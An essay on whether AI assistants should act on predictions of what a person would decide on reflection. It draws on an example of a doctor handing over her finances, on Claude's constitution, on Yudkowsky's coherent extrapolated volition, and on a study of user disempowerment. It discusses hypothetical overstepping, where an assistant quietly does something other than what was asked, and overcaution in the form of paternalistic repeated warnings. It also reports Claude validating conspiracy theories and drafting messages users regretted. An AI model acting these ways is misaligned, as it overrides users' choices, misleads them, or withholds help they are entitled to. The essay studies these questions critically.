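# Predicting what a person would decide on reflection instead of asking them to reflect

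## Two ways to learn what someone would decide on reflection

People often change their minds about what they want once they have had time to think. An AI assistant that acts for someone can account for this in two ways. It can help the person think and then wait for their answer, or it can build a model of the person from their messages, records and past choices, predict what they would decide on reflection, and act on the prediction. Outside AI, philosophers have long asked whether a person's good depends on what they would want with fuller information, and doctors regularly have to decide for unconscious patients by predicting what those patients would have chosen.

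Suppose Ruth, a hospital doctor, has $90,000 in savings, most of it in an account that pays almost no interest, and gives about $5,000 a year to charity. After a run of night shifts, she tells her AI assistant, which has access to her accounts, to take over her savings and her giving permanently and to stop asking her about them. The assistant could treat her message as final and manage the money and choose the charities from that evening on. It could instead predict what she would decide if she were rested. From what it knows of her, it might conclude that she would hand over the savings but keep control of the giving, and arrange things that way without asking her again. Or it could help her think it over by explaining what a permanent handover covers and how hard it would be to undo, perhaps suggest that she talk to her sister, and leave the accounts alone until she answers.

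Consumer products are close to this. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company's personal agent Muse can pay for purchases across the internet, remembers details that a person mentioned only once, and makes suggestions unprompted. PYMNTS's *Meta Targets Mass Market Automation With New Muse AI Agent* describes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app but comes back when it needs approval to send an email or make a purchase. Experts cited in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) want limits and oversight for agents that move money. Ruth wants a permanent handover with no further questions, which would remove the approval step.

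Ruth is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf an assistant acts. *Actual reflection* is thinking that the principal really does before giving a verdict, whether alone, with others or with an assistant. An *idealized verdict* is what the principal would conclude under better conditions, such as more information, more time and fewer errors. *Extrapolation* is predicting an idealized verdict from evidence about the principal as they are. An *idealization procedure* specifies what to add or correct to create the better conditions, in what order and for how long. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists many candidates for this procedure, including access to all relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, greater willpower or empathy, and consistency.

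What a person decides after actually reflecting can differ from the idealized verdict. Ruth might think for a week, still get compound interest wrong, and so reach a different answer than she would have without the error. An assistant's good intentions don't guarantee that it will reach the idealized verdict either. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned under this definition, as long as it believed they wanted apples. All three responses to Ruth could come from an assistant that is trying to do what she wants.

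### Which predictions anyone can check

"Predicting what Ruth wants" may mean predicting what she will say now. The assistant expects she will confirm the handover if asked, and it can check this prediction by sending her a single message.

Predicting what a person would decide on reflection may mean predicting what she will say after an expected event, for example after her night shifts end in March or after she reads her first annual statement. Someone can check this prediction by waiting until after the event and remembering to ask her.

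Or it may mean predicting what she would say under conditions that will never occur, for instance if she knew everything relevant about every charity, had a free year to think and had no biases. A prediction's *ground truth* is the observable outcome against which someone can score it. Ruth's answers tonight and in March can both serve as ground truth, but nobody can observe what a fully informed Ruth would say, so a prediction of that answer can't be scored, however capable the assistant is.

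*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to predict people's slower judgments from their quick ones. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements required rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and others were claims from American politics that the volunteers could research online. Each volunteer answered within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise the answer twice, with three or six more minutes for the last revision. Algorithms had to predict this last answer. Their score was the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the volunteer gave, so lower is better.

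On the estimation questions, predicting 50% every time gave an error of 0.138, and the best algorithm reached 0.098. The researchers also gave a model the correct answers and had it predict that everybody would give them with full confidence. Its error was 0.216, much worse than predicting 50% throughout. Replacing full confidence with the confidence people typically showed reduced the error to 0.111. So knowing the right answer helps to predict a person's answer only when combined with some knowledge of how close people get to the right one. Ruth's assistant may know which savings account is best, but it can't predict from that alone what Ruth will say after a weekend's thought.

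These numbers are weak evidence. Evans and colleagues themselves describe the dataset as problematic, because a few extra minutes changed people's answers less than they had hoped and they could hardly tell real differences between volunteers from noise. The design is still useful, because someone actually does the slow thinking and the prediction is compared with the answer they reach.

*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, an essay that proposes training AI to predict what users would produce with more time, energy or resources, gives three cases that stretch that design progressively further. The first is a short story that the user would write alone in a few hours, which could easily happen. The second is a story that the user would spend a year on, which takes some extrapolation to predict. According to the essay, extra time can make the correct prediction quite unclear, for example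 when a user spends a year perfecting one email to a manager. In the third case, the user has money to hire editors or a film crew, so the predictor must also simulate other people, some of whom may have their own aims or deceive the user.

Ruth's case is similar. An assistant that predicts what she would decide after a free weekend could ask her to spend real weekends on a few of the decisions and compare the results with its predictions. If those predictions were accurate, that would be evidence that its predictions for the other decisions were accurate too. It would provide little evidence about what Ruth would decide after a year of study, and even less about what she would decide with full information.

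Waiting for a later answer also has a problem, because acting on a prediction may change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Those people made their own choices, and the effect may not extend to choices an assistant makes for someone. If it does, Ruth might approve of the arrangement a year later partly because it was chosen for her.

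### Where assumptions enter

An extrapolation needs a starting point, a procedure to apply to it, and a prediction of how the person will respond to the procedure. The assistant has to make assumptions about all three.

**The starting values.** Ruth's values are hard to infer from what she does with her money. Her savings sit in an account that pays almost no interest, perhaps because she wants cash within reach, or perhaps because she never got round to moving it. *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?* (The Investor, 2026) cites an estimate that £327 billion lies in accounts paying under 1.5% interest, and attributes such neglect to inertia and busy lives. That may well be right for most of the money, but neglect and deliberate choice produce the same bank statement. Similarly, if Ruth has supported one animal shelter for ten years, she may care about animals, or she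 may have a friend who runs the place. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which Betty feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from a wish to impress a friend.

Even a plain statement needs interpreting. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values, and these layers can conflict. If Ruth writes "Stop asking me" after a night shift, she might want relief that evening, or she might be expressing a settled view about how she wishes to live. The assistant must decide which layer the statement belongs to before extrapolating from it.

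**The idealization procedure.** In another of Carlsmith's cases, Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that giving the same sum to the Against Malaria Foundation would be expected to save several lives, and he would want to donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. A procedure that adds vividness would therefore lead him to donate. A procedure that has him consider the matter without strong feeling could lead him to buy the piano, and Carlsmith counts dispassion among the possible ideals too. Denny starts with the same values under both procedures, so whoever picks the procedure does much to determine the verdict. The assistant would be handling similar sums for Ruth, who has asked it to take over her giving.

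**The way this person changes their mind.** Suppose the assistant has the starting values right and everyone agrees on the procedure, which is to remove contradictions. Carlsmith's Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two situations don't differ in any morally relevant way. He cannot keep all three beliefs. If he had to give one up, he would drop the claim that the situations are alike, and his spending would stay the same. Someone else with the same three beliefs might decide that buying the suit was wrong and start giving away far more. The assistant can't tell from the beliefs and the procedure alone which of them Ruth resembles.

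A predictor that lacks this knowledge of the individual has to rely on what it knows about people in general. One of the two best methods in the experiment by Evans and colleagues pooled everybody's judgments on a question, ignored who had made them, and assumed that opinions change linearly over time. The researchers took its success as a further sign of weakness in their data. An assistant with little evidence about Ruth would be in much the same position, but its general picture of how people change their minds would come from its training and would be harder to inspect.

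Evidence bears on the three kinds of assumption in different ways. Ruth can correct a wrong guess about the shelter in one sentence. If the assistant has a record of her past changes of mind, it can use them to help predict how she will change it next time. But no fact about Denny shows that vivid imagination is a better guide than calm, so the choice of procedure is partly a value judgment. Ruth can say which procedure she would trust, though she might revise that answer on reflection too.

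### Why the choice matters beyond one person

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing control. As AI gradually takes over human labor and thinking, the controls that depend on human participation, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken. Ruth's handover would be one step in this process. If her assistant acts on predicted verdicts, the results may still look like her choices long after she has stopped making any. The paper also lists AI delegates that advocate for people's interests as a possible remedy, but these would help only if they represent those people accurately. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is among the critiques of the hypothesis.

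### Reasons for predicting and reasons for asking

One advantage of predicting is speed. Interest rates change while Ruth is on the ward, and an assistant that must wait for her will sometimes act too late. Another is scale, because careful judgment takes a long time. Evans and colleagues stress this with the example of a video lecture whose errors take five hours of fact-checking to find. Nobody could supply millions of evaluations that each took that long. A household's finances involve far fewer decisions, but Ruth still cannot give a weekend to each.

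Ruth's answer also depends on her state when she is asked. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people put too much weight on immediate rewards, and that hunger and scarcity shift what they choose. If the assistant asks at the end of a night shift, her answer will reflect her tiredness, whereas a prediction can at least aim at what she would say when rested. The wording of the question also affects her answer, so the answer doesn't simply report a preference she already had. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the probabilities are identical.

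That last finding can also count in favor of asking. If people partly form their preferences while answering, there may be no settled answer to predict before Ruth reflects. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) holds that reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences in new situations, and a permanent handover to an AI is a new situation for Ruth. Carlsmith has a related worry about leaving such matters to a hypothetical self, which has authority over a person only if that person chooses to grant it.

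Asking can also bring out things that Ruth's records do not contain. She may be thinking of leaving medicine, for example, or her sister may soon need money. A question also gives her the chance to object before the money is moved. But it interrupts her when she has asked for no more interruptions, and the assistant's wording may push her towards one answer. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to weigh the importance of a decision and its own confidence against the annoyance of asking, and adds that it may get this wrong and stay silent when it should have asked.

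## Claude's constitution: reliance a person would endorse on reflection

Anthropic trains its AI model Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, a long description of how Claude should behave. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, also wrote *On the limits of idealized values*. The constitution gives a test for when people may depend on Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Anthropic published the text on January 21, 2026. The copy on its website in late November contains the same sentence about reliance, and the nearby edits only correct grammar.

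Because of the word "would", Claude has to predict what people would conclude if they considered whether to rely on it. Most people who ask Claude for help haven't done so. The passage doesn't specify how long they would reflect or what they would learn while reflecting, so Claude has to decide that too. Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to fixed rules, and Askell and colleagues accept that this makes Claude's behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. They think clear rules make more sense where mistakes would be very serious.

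### What Claude has to estimate

Suppose a man asks Claude for a script that renames 400 photos by date. To apply the test, Claude has to decide what he is relying on it for, which might be this one script or, if he asks for scripts every day, all of his programming. It has to estimate what he cares about, such as getting the photos renamed, saving time or learning to program. It then has to assume some form of reflection, estimate what he would conclude, and judge whether it is sure enough of that conclusion to act without asking him.

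Claude's constitution gives an example of acceptable reliance in which someone asks for a piece of code and might not want a lesson in writing it. A man who asks for a script to rename his photos is a similar case. It is easy to predict what he would want on reflection because the answer hardly depends on how he reflects. He would probably still just want his photos renamed after thinking for an hour or a month, or after surveying all the available programming courses. A wrong prediction would also do little harm, since he can reply that he would like an explanation.

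It's harder to say what he would endorse after a year of daily scripts that he can't read. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily leave him worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS. They consider the loss disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. People hardly need to know how to rename photos for any of these purposes, but a programmer who has to decide whether software is safe to release might need to be able to read code.

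The constitution treats a request for code differently if the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities. This stated aim is better evidence than a guess based on what people who request code usually want, but Claude still has to decide whether it applies to the current request. A man who said in March that he wanted to learn to program might ask in June for a finished script an hour before a deadline. He may be glad of the script that evening and still regret relying on finished scripts all summer. Askell and colleagues write only that the situation "is different", which leaves open whether Claude should withhold the script, explain it line by line, or hand it over and offer a lesson later.

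The same exception covers other cases in which Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. This adds a second standard, because people sometimes endorse things that are bad for them. A junior lawyer might think carefully and decide to have Claude write all her letters, even though her career would go better if she learned to write them herself. If a person's good is whatever they would want with full information, the two standards might coincide once her reflection was good enough. Otherwise, Claude has to choose between what she would probably decide and what it thinks is in her interest, and the passage doesn't specify which should prevail.

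The third example is someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give that support while making clear that it matters for the person to have other good sources of it. Predicting whether the person would endorse depending on Claude is then less important, because the response is reasonable either way. The response assumes that people are generally better off with other people to support them. That is probably right for most people, but Claude often can't tell from one conversation who else a person has. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with moderate or severe dependence on Claude, roughly a quarter of users had no working support system, because the alternatives were absent, estranged or rejected. Some of those users might welcome encouragement to find other support. Others may have tried for years, thought about it at length, and concluded that talking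 to Claude is the best they have.

For cases like these, Askell and colleagues refer Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. According to that wisdom, they write, fostering isolation is corrosive and encouraging genuine connection shows care. This is a sensible default, but it is a general view of what makes a life go well, and Claude would apply it even to someone who has reflected and disagrees, as well as to someone who hasn't thought about it. Experiments with AI voters, covered later, directly examine how far a model's default stance affects its predictions.

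### The clauses that limit prediction

Other parts of the constitution restrict what Claude may do with its predictions. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. It should respect people's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

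Askell and colleagues also illustrate these limits with code. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. If Claude notices other bugs while it works, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. In both examples, Claude's estimate of what the user would want affects what it tells them, but the user still decides.

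This partly settles how Claude should respond to Ruth's request for a permanent handover. The money is hers, so Claude shouldn't refuse just because it thinks she ought to manage it herself. It also shouldn't take over only the savings and leave the giving to her without telling her, even if it has concluded that this is what she really wants. She asked for something else, and she might not find out for months. The bug examples suggest that Claude should tell her if it expects her to regret giving up control of her donations.

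They don't show what Claude should do if she hears the warning and repeats the request. Respect for her right to decide seems to favor carrying it out. But after a permanent handover she would no longer make these decisions, and the instruction to respect her choices doesn't explain how to weigh tonight's choice against all the later ones she would give up. The user with the bug doesn't have this problem because he can change the code back tomorrow.

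The instruction to ask about ambiguity helps with the wording of her message. "Permanently" could mean until she changes her mind or with no way back, and one question would settle which. If she says she means no way back, her request is clear, but Claude may still expect her to regret it by the spring. The instruction doesn't cover a clear request that she might not endorse on reflection. Christiano's aligned assistant would also consider how important the decision is before choosing whether to ask. Claude could use its general judgment to do the same, but the instruction doesn't require it.

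The constitution also recognizes drawbacks to asking. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and they treat the risk of excessive caution as just as real as the risk of harm. If Claude responds to Ruth's message by explaining compound interest, recommending a delay and bringing up her sister on three evenings in a row, she could fairly call that paternalistic. The constitution describes how much latitude to give users as a difficult question, because wellbeing and potential harm have to be weighed against autonomy.

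### How OpenAI and Microsoft approach it

OpenAI's Model Spec, the written rules for its models, emphasizes instructions more than Claude's constitution does. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic also ranks the parties that instruct Claude, but it wants Claude to attend to the user's long-term flourishing as well. Claude therefore has more occasions to predict, and mispredict, what someone would endorse on reflection.

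A chain of command is most useful when instructions conflict. In Ruth's case they don't, unless her assistant's developer has prohibited such handovers. A model that follows her instruction faithfully still has to work out what "permanently" covers, and ranking her below the developer doesn't help with that. OpenAI's stated goals for the Spec include deploying models that empower users. That goal could support either doing what Ruth asks or keeping her in a position to decide, depending on how one defines empowerment.

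Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page text meant to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence and to guide Microsoft's models from 2027.

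Human control over superintelligence is different from one person's control over her savings. Even if Microsoft could stop and correct Ruth's assistant at any moment, the assistant could still be choosing all her charities by guesswork. Control makes a wrong guess less serious because someone can reverse it. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and Ruth has asked not to hear about her accounts again.

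### What users later thought of relying on Claude

The most direct way to check the constitution's test would be to find out what people later think of having relied on Claude. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence on this by analyzing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Anthropic published the constitution about a month later, so the data can show how people relied on Claude but not how well Claude follows the published text.

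The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, to take on value judgments that weren't authentically theirs, or to act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for these outcomes. A user who regularly delegates significant decisions to Claude counts as a moderate case, and one who delegates many decisions across different areas of life counts as severe. Ruth's request would probably count as at least moderate. However, Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself. It depends on whether the results fit the person's values, and Claude would have to predict that for Ruth too.

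A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" counts as agreement where a human chose "moderate".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development. So the constitution's easy example, the person who just wants code, comes from an area where this kind of risk is low, while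 its example of emotional support is much closer to the high-risk areas.

The researchers also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The researchers suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want in the long run, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. If the second explanation is right, many of these users might endorse their reliance on reflection too, but the ratings can't show which explanation is right. The comparison is also limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

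Developers often use people's ratings to train a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over someone's judgment. For each prompt, they generated up to 32 responses and let the preference model choose the best. Choosing from more responses neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much. The preference model was trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, but it still didn't reliably avoid such answers. This would be unsurprising if it had mainly learned to predict people's immediate satisfaction, which may differ from their considered verdict.

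In 0.018% of the December conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had actually acted against their own values. One group of about 50 cases involved people who had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately, writing that the message hadn't felt like their own and that they should have trusted their intuition. In the rated sample, conversations with signs of such actions scored well below average, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs.

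This kind of regret comes later than a thumbs up, but it doesn't necessarily come from reflection. Some of these messages led to rejection, blocking or damaged relationships, so the senders may have been judging the outcome. Someone whose message went well had less reason to come back and reconsider, even if Claude had written all of it.

False beliefs are a harder case. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had adopted a distorted picture of reality, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated. Most of these people still held the false belief. Among rated conversations, such cases scored above average. If asked to reflect, many of these users might have sincerely endorsed relying on Claude because they thought it had helped them see the truth. With accurate information, they would probably have changed their minds. Whether their reliance was acceptable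 under the constitution therefore depends on whether "reflection" includes correcting false beliefs, which a survey of their opinions couldn't settle.

Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so the low rates of regret don't mean that almost everybody was content. They regard their figures as a likely lower bound. They found no sign in the December sample of people acting on value judgments that weren't their own, but they warn that people can drift from their values for years without noticing. They also didn't count the users who thought about their reliance and were glad of it. The data therefore reveal some cases where predicting endorsement would have been wrong, but not the share of users for whom it would have been right.

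Randomized trials avoid some of these problems because they follow the same people over time. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained interaction with AI, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or wellbeing. These results are a reason to doubt that heavy personal use does people much good. They're weaker evidence about whether people would endorse their use, since someone might be no happier for using Claude and still be glad, on reflection, of the time it saved.

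Sharma and colleagues recommend that future work interview users and follow them across several conversations. They also suggest that assistants could check in with people periodically, as friends do. A check-in would let Claude compare its prediction with what the person later says. Ruth, however, has told her assistant to stop asking that kind of question.

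## Coherent extrapolated volition: what has to be assumed to compute a reflective verdict

Claude's constitution relies on what people would endorse on reflection but doesn't define that reflection. More than twenty years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had tried to define it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a future AI far more intelligent than people should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. Much of the difficulty arises even with one person, and the essay explains most of its ideas through the example of a man called Fred.

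Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A and his *volition* is for box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle which to do, and only the first two leave the choice with him.

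Yudkowsky describes in several ways what goes wrong if Fred simply gets box A. Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen differently, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. These descriptions lead to the same verdict about the diamond, but they might not about Ruth. If she permanently lets the assistant decide where her donations go, she might be content and never regret it, even though she would have refused had she known how it would pick the charities. An assistant that predicts regret would then approve the handover, while one that predicts her informed choice would not.

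### The conditions for Fred's reflection

Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. He might learn, for example, which box holds the diamond. Yudkowsky includes thinking better in thinking faster. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week of thought. Growing up with other people matters because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently. The extrapolation should count only the desires that Fred would want it to count.

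*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and other editors, lists slightly different conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. The list doesn't include growing up together. Ruth might reach one verdict after years of talking with her sister and colleagues and another after reasoning alone at a computer's speed, so the two versions could give her different answers.

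Knowing more is the easiest condition to approximate, because someone can ask Fred which box he would want if the diamond were in B. Kazeev and Phan (2026) say in *Position* that such questions improve on ordinary feedback, but only partially, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers. Fred might refuse to consider that he could be wrong about box A, yet still be indignant when it turned out to be empty.

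Predicting what someone would decide if they were the person they wish to be requires more judgment. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that can read Fred's mind discovers that his real motive is hatred, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition.

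Few people would object to that result, but the AI reaches it by giving Fred's wish to lose his hatred more authority than the hatred itself. Carlsmith points out that both are desires and asks why a desire about other desires should take priority. The answer is less obvious when nobody's life is at stake. Ruth may dislike managing money and also wish she enjoyed it. An assistant would keep sending her statements if it favored the wish, but would manage the accounts for her if it favored the dislike.

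### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes the reliability of an extrapolation with three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow rather than predictably wanting or not wanting one. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

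If another bank offers a better rate on otherwise identical terms, the prediction that Ruth would want to switch probably involves a short distance. Whether she would give up control of her donations is harder to predict. The spread may be large, because her answer could depend on what she reads or whom she talks to. There may also be muddle, if she resents every question about charities but also every donation the assistant makes without asking. More data about Ruth can reduce the part of the spread that comes from the assistant's ignorance, but it can't resolve a conflict within Ruth.

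Yudkowsky wanted these quantities to count much more heavily against a recommendation to do something than against a warning not to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, a shaky prediction that Ruth would regret the handover might justify keeping it reversible, but not choosing charities for her. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky moved this rule out of the core proposal because it could make a flawed first version of the AI's procedure too hard to replace. The rule still suits a personal assistant, since a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken permanent change.

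When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Ruth's assistant could similarly ask Ruth when it can't predict her decision well enough.

Yudkowsky recommends a stricter limit between friends. They shouldn't extrapolate each other's volition past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky makes an exception for a very powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between murder and a genie granting Fred a wish that would kill him, just because Fred had ordered it to stop arguing. Ruth's assistant can do more damage than most friends, but it doesn't have the detailed model of her mind that Yudkowsky imagines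 for his AI. Its predictions are closer to a friend's, which is a reason to apply the friend's rule to it in all but the most dangerous cases.

### A judge who can only say no

Yudkowsky considers appointing a *last judge* to check the AI's conclusions before it does anything irrevocable. The judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person, would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but couldn't change the plan. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes, because anyone who could adjust the outcome would be imposing their own values on everybody else.

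People who can use a veto often enough can steer the outcome with it. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try about three procedures, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, the information needed to pick one option out of three (log₂ 3). Picking one out of sixteen takes four bits, and Yudkowsky calls it gerrymandering to keep trying procedures until a result suits the programmers especially well. An assistant could do this to Ruth without meaning to. If it modeled her reflection in sixteen ways and reported the result it found most sensible, the verdict would depend a good deal on the assistant's own opinions.

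A judge may also reject good results. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the year 2000, and expects that interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. A judge who vetoed whatever seemed shocking would block moral progress along with mistakes. Ruth is the natural judge of predictions about Ruth, and her veto should work well on short-distance predictions, which she can easily understand. Her veto is less informative at a medium distance, where she might reject a surprising verdict because it is wrong or because she hasn't yet done the thinking that would lead her to it.

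### Whether better-informed desires deserve more authority

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should consult an idealized self. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) answers this challenge on behalf of theories on which something is good for a person because she wants it, or would want it if suitably informed.

Enoch compares idealizing a person to maintaining a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which the watch may fail to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to charge it. Similarly, if Ruth's desires are what make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. Correcting them seems to make sense only if some things are good for her whatever she wants, which defenders of these theories deny. Enoch therefore thinks they must choose between actual desires,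 which have a natural claim to authority but often give implausible results, and idealized desires, which give better results but lack a justification that these defenders can accept. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly aim to revise the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel notes that many prominent defenders do this.

Sobel himself replies that information shows people what their options would really be like. A careful test of someone's favorite ice cream might have them clean their palate between flavors, keep them equally hungry throughout, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavor. The testers only need to make sure that the person is responding to the ice cream, which doesn't require an opinion about which flavor should win.

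Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig the result would choose full information as the standard, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. This helps defend the philosophers' motives, but the same difficulty is a problem for an assistant that has to predict what that person would decide.

Enoch responded to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *Normative Reasons* defends idealization with an analogy to color. Even if an object's color depends on how people respond to it, we can still specify the conditions under which their responses count. For example, a white shirt looks red under a red lamp, but nobody concludes that it has changed color.

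Sobel's reply supports giving a modeled Ruth facts about what a permanent handover would be like. It gives less support to making her calmer, more empathetic or more consistent, because those changes affect how she responds as well as what she is responding to. Carlsmith makes a related point about eight cases that seem to favor idealizing. He thinks only one of them, in which Alfred cares for a "puppy" that is really a robot without feelings, involves a straightforward factual mistake. The others, including Denny's piano and Giovanni's suit, require deciding which of the person's attitudes to trust.

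Even adding information causes problems when the goal is a fully informed person. In the 1990s, Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati separately questioned whether a fully informed self could judge a person's options. Sobel doubted that one mind could know from the inside what every possible life would be like, because some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who remembers living in twenty cities, for example, cannot fully appreciate what it is like never to have left a village. Rosati argued that learning so much would change the person, and that the changed person's judgments might then have no special authority for the original one.

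Carlsmith imagines himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version of him recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the present Carlsmith couldn't understand, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a severe mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same changes. But a novel with no falsehoods might also turn an altruist into an egoist who is glad to have read it, and it isn't clear whether "full information" should include reading that novel.

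One way to avoid such alien advisers is to idealize in small steps and let each version of the person approve the next. Carlsmith finds it easier to trust an imagined self that can observe anything in space and time but isn't much smarter than he is. Small steps make each change easier to judge, but a long series of them could still produce a version that the original person would have rejected.

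### How the procedure and its order change the verdict

Carlsmith considers whether one procedure might be right for everyone, whatever they think of it. The most plausible candidate is giving people full information, but Giovanni could have full information and still not know which of his three beliefs to drop, or how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition.

The method of reflection could instead be whichever one Ruth now trusts. But she may be torn between several methods, and her choice could be a mistake. Carlsmith notes that some people might choose to lock in their current beliefs before learning much.

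If a person's idealized attitudes were to choose the idealization procedure, someone would first have to decide how to idealize her. The resulting self's approval of the procedure isn't enough to justify it either, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Yudkowsky tried to escape this circle by working in stages. An AI can first predict what Ruth would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, rather than if she were wiser, and then use that prediction to define the next stage. But the first stage influences all the later ones, and in his proposal the programmers choose it.

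The order in which a person considers arguments can affect her conclusion, even when the arguments are the same. Suppose Ruth gives $5,000 a year to an animal shelter and is about to hear two arguments. The first is that her money should go wherever it does the most good. The second is that long-term support creates an obligation, and a donor shouldn't abandon an organization that has come to rely on her. Ruth will be convinced by whichever argument she hears first, and once she has accepted a principle, she rejects any argument that conflicts with it.

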